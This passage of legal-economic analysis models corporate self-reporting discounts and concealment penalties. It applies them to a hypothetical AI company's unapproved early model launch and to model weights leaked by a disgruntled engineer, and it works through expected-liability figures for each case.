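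Discounts for compliance programs have similar effects. With the highest fine, the company adopts a program that raises the chance of detection from 40 to 60 percent in return for a 40 percent discount. It then nearly triples its misconduct, and total harm rises by 22 percent. If the law required the same program without the discount, harm would fall by 28 percent. This is a good argument for requiring two-person release controls instead of rewarding companies that choose them.

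Admati and colleagues' model assumes that fines are too low to make misconduct unprofitable. Arlen and Kraakman would set penalties high enough to cover the harm even after the discount, so the model does not refute their proposal. It is a stronger objection to policies that forgive the whole fine. The model also leaves out the money the government saves on investigations, which earlier economists treated as a main benefit of self-reporting.

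### The early launch and the published weights

The early launch fits the model fairly well. The company gains customers from it, so managers might tolerate the breach, collect fees for a few weeks and then report it for a discount. To prevent this, the law could make the company give up all revenue from the unapproved period and reserve the discount for reports made within a few days. A company that withdrew the AI model on the first morning would lose little by reporting, and the criminals might never find it.

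Reporting is much more expensive for the company after the attack. Suppose a court would certainly hold it liable for $200 million if the attack were linked to its model, but outsiders have only a 50 percent chance of making that link if the company says nothing. Staying silent would then cost $100 million on average, compared with $200 million for reporting. Because the company would pay a separate concealment penalty only if the attack were traced, that penalty would have to exceed $200 million to make reporting cheaper. Waiving California's $1 million penalty would make almost no difference.

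If the engineer publishes the weights out of a grudge, the company doesn't profit from the breach, so a discount is unlikely to encourage more breaches. Nobody can recall the files, but a report could still help factories fix their software before criminals use the model. The attack is harder to trace, though. Suppose outsiders have a 20 percent chance of linking it to the company, and the factory owners would then have a 25 percent chance of proving it guarded the weights carelessly. Reporting costs the company $50 million on average, and silence costs $10 million, so the penalty for concealment would again have to exceed $200 million.

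Good controls greatly reduce the penalty needed. If the company guarded the weights so well that the owners had only a 5 percent chance of winning, reporting would cost it $10 million and staying silent would cost $2 million, so a penalty above $40 million would be enough. Good compliance therefore makes reporting cheaper after a leak, but not after an early launch, because the company is then vicariously liable however good its controls were.

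After a leak, Ramakrishnan's extra damages for failing to disclose would work less well than a separate penalty, because the company would owe them only if the owners won their claim. With a 25 percent chance of winning, the extra damages would have to exceed $800 million, four times the owners' loss. Courts might well refuse to enforce an award that large if they applied the constitutional limits on punitive damages. The state could collect a separate penalty for concealment even if the owners lost, because the penalty would not depend on whether the company had guarded the weights carelessly.
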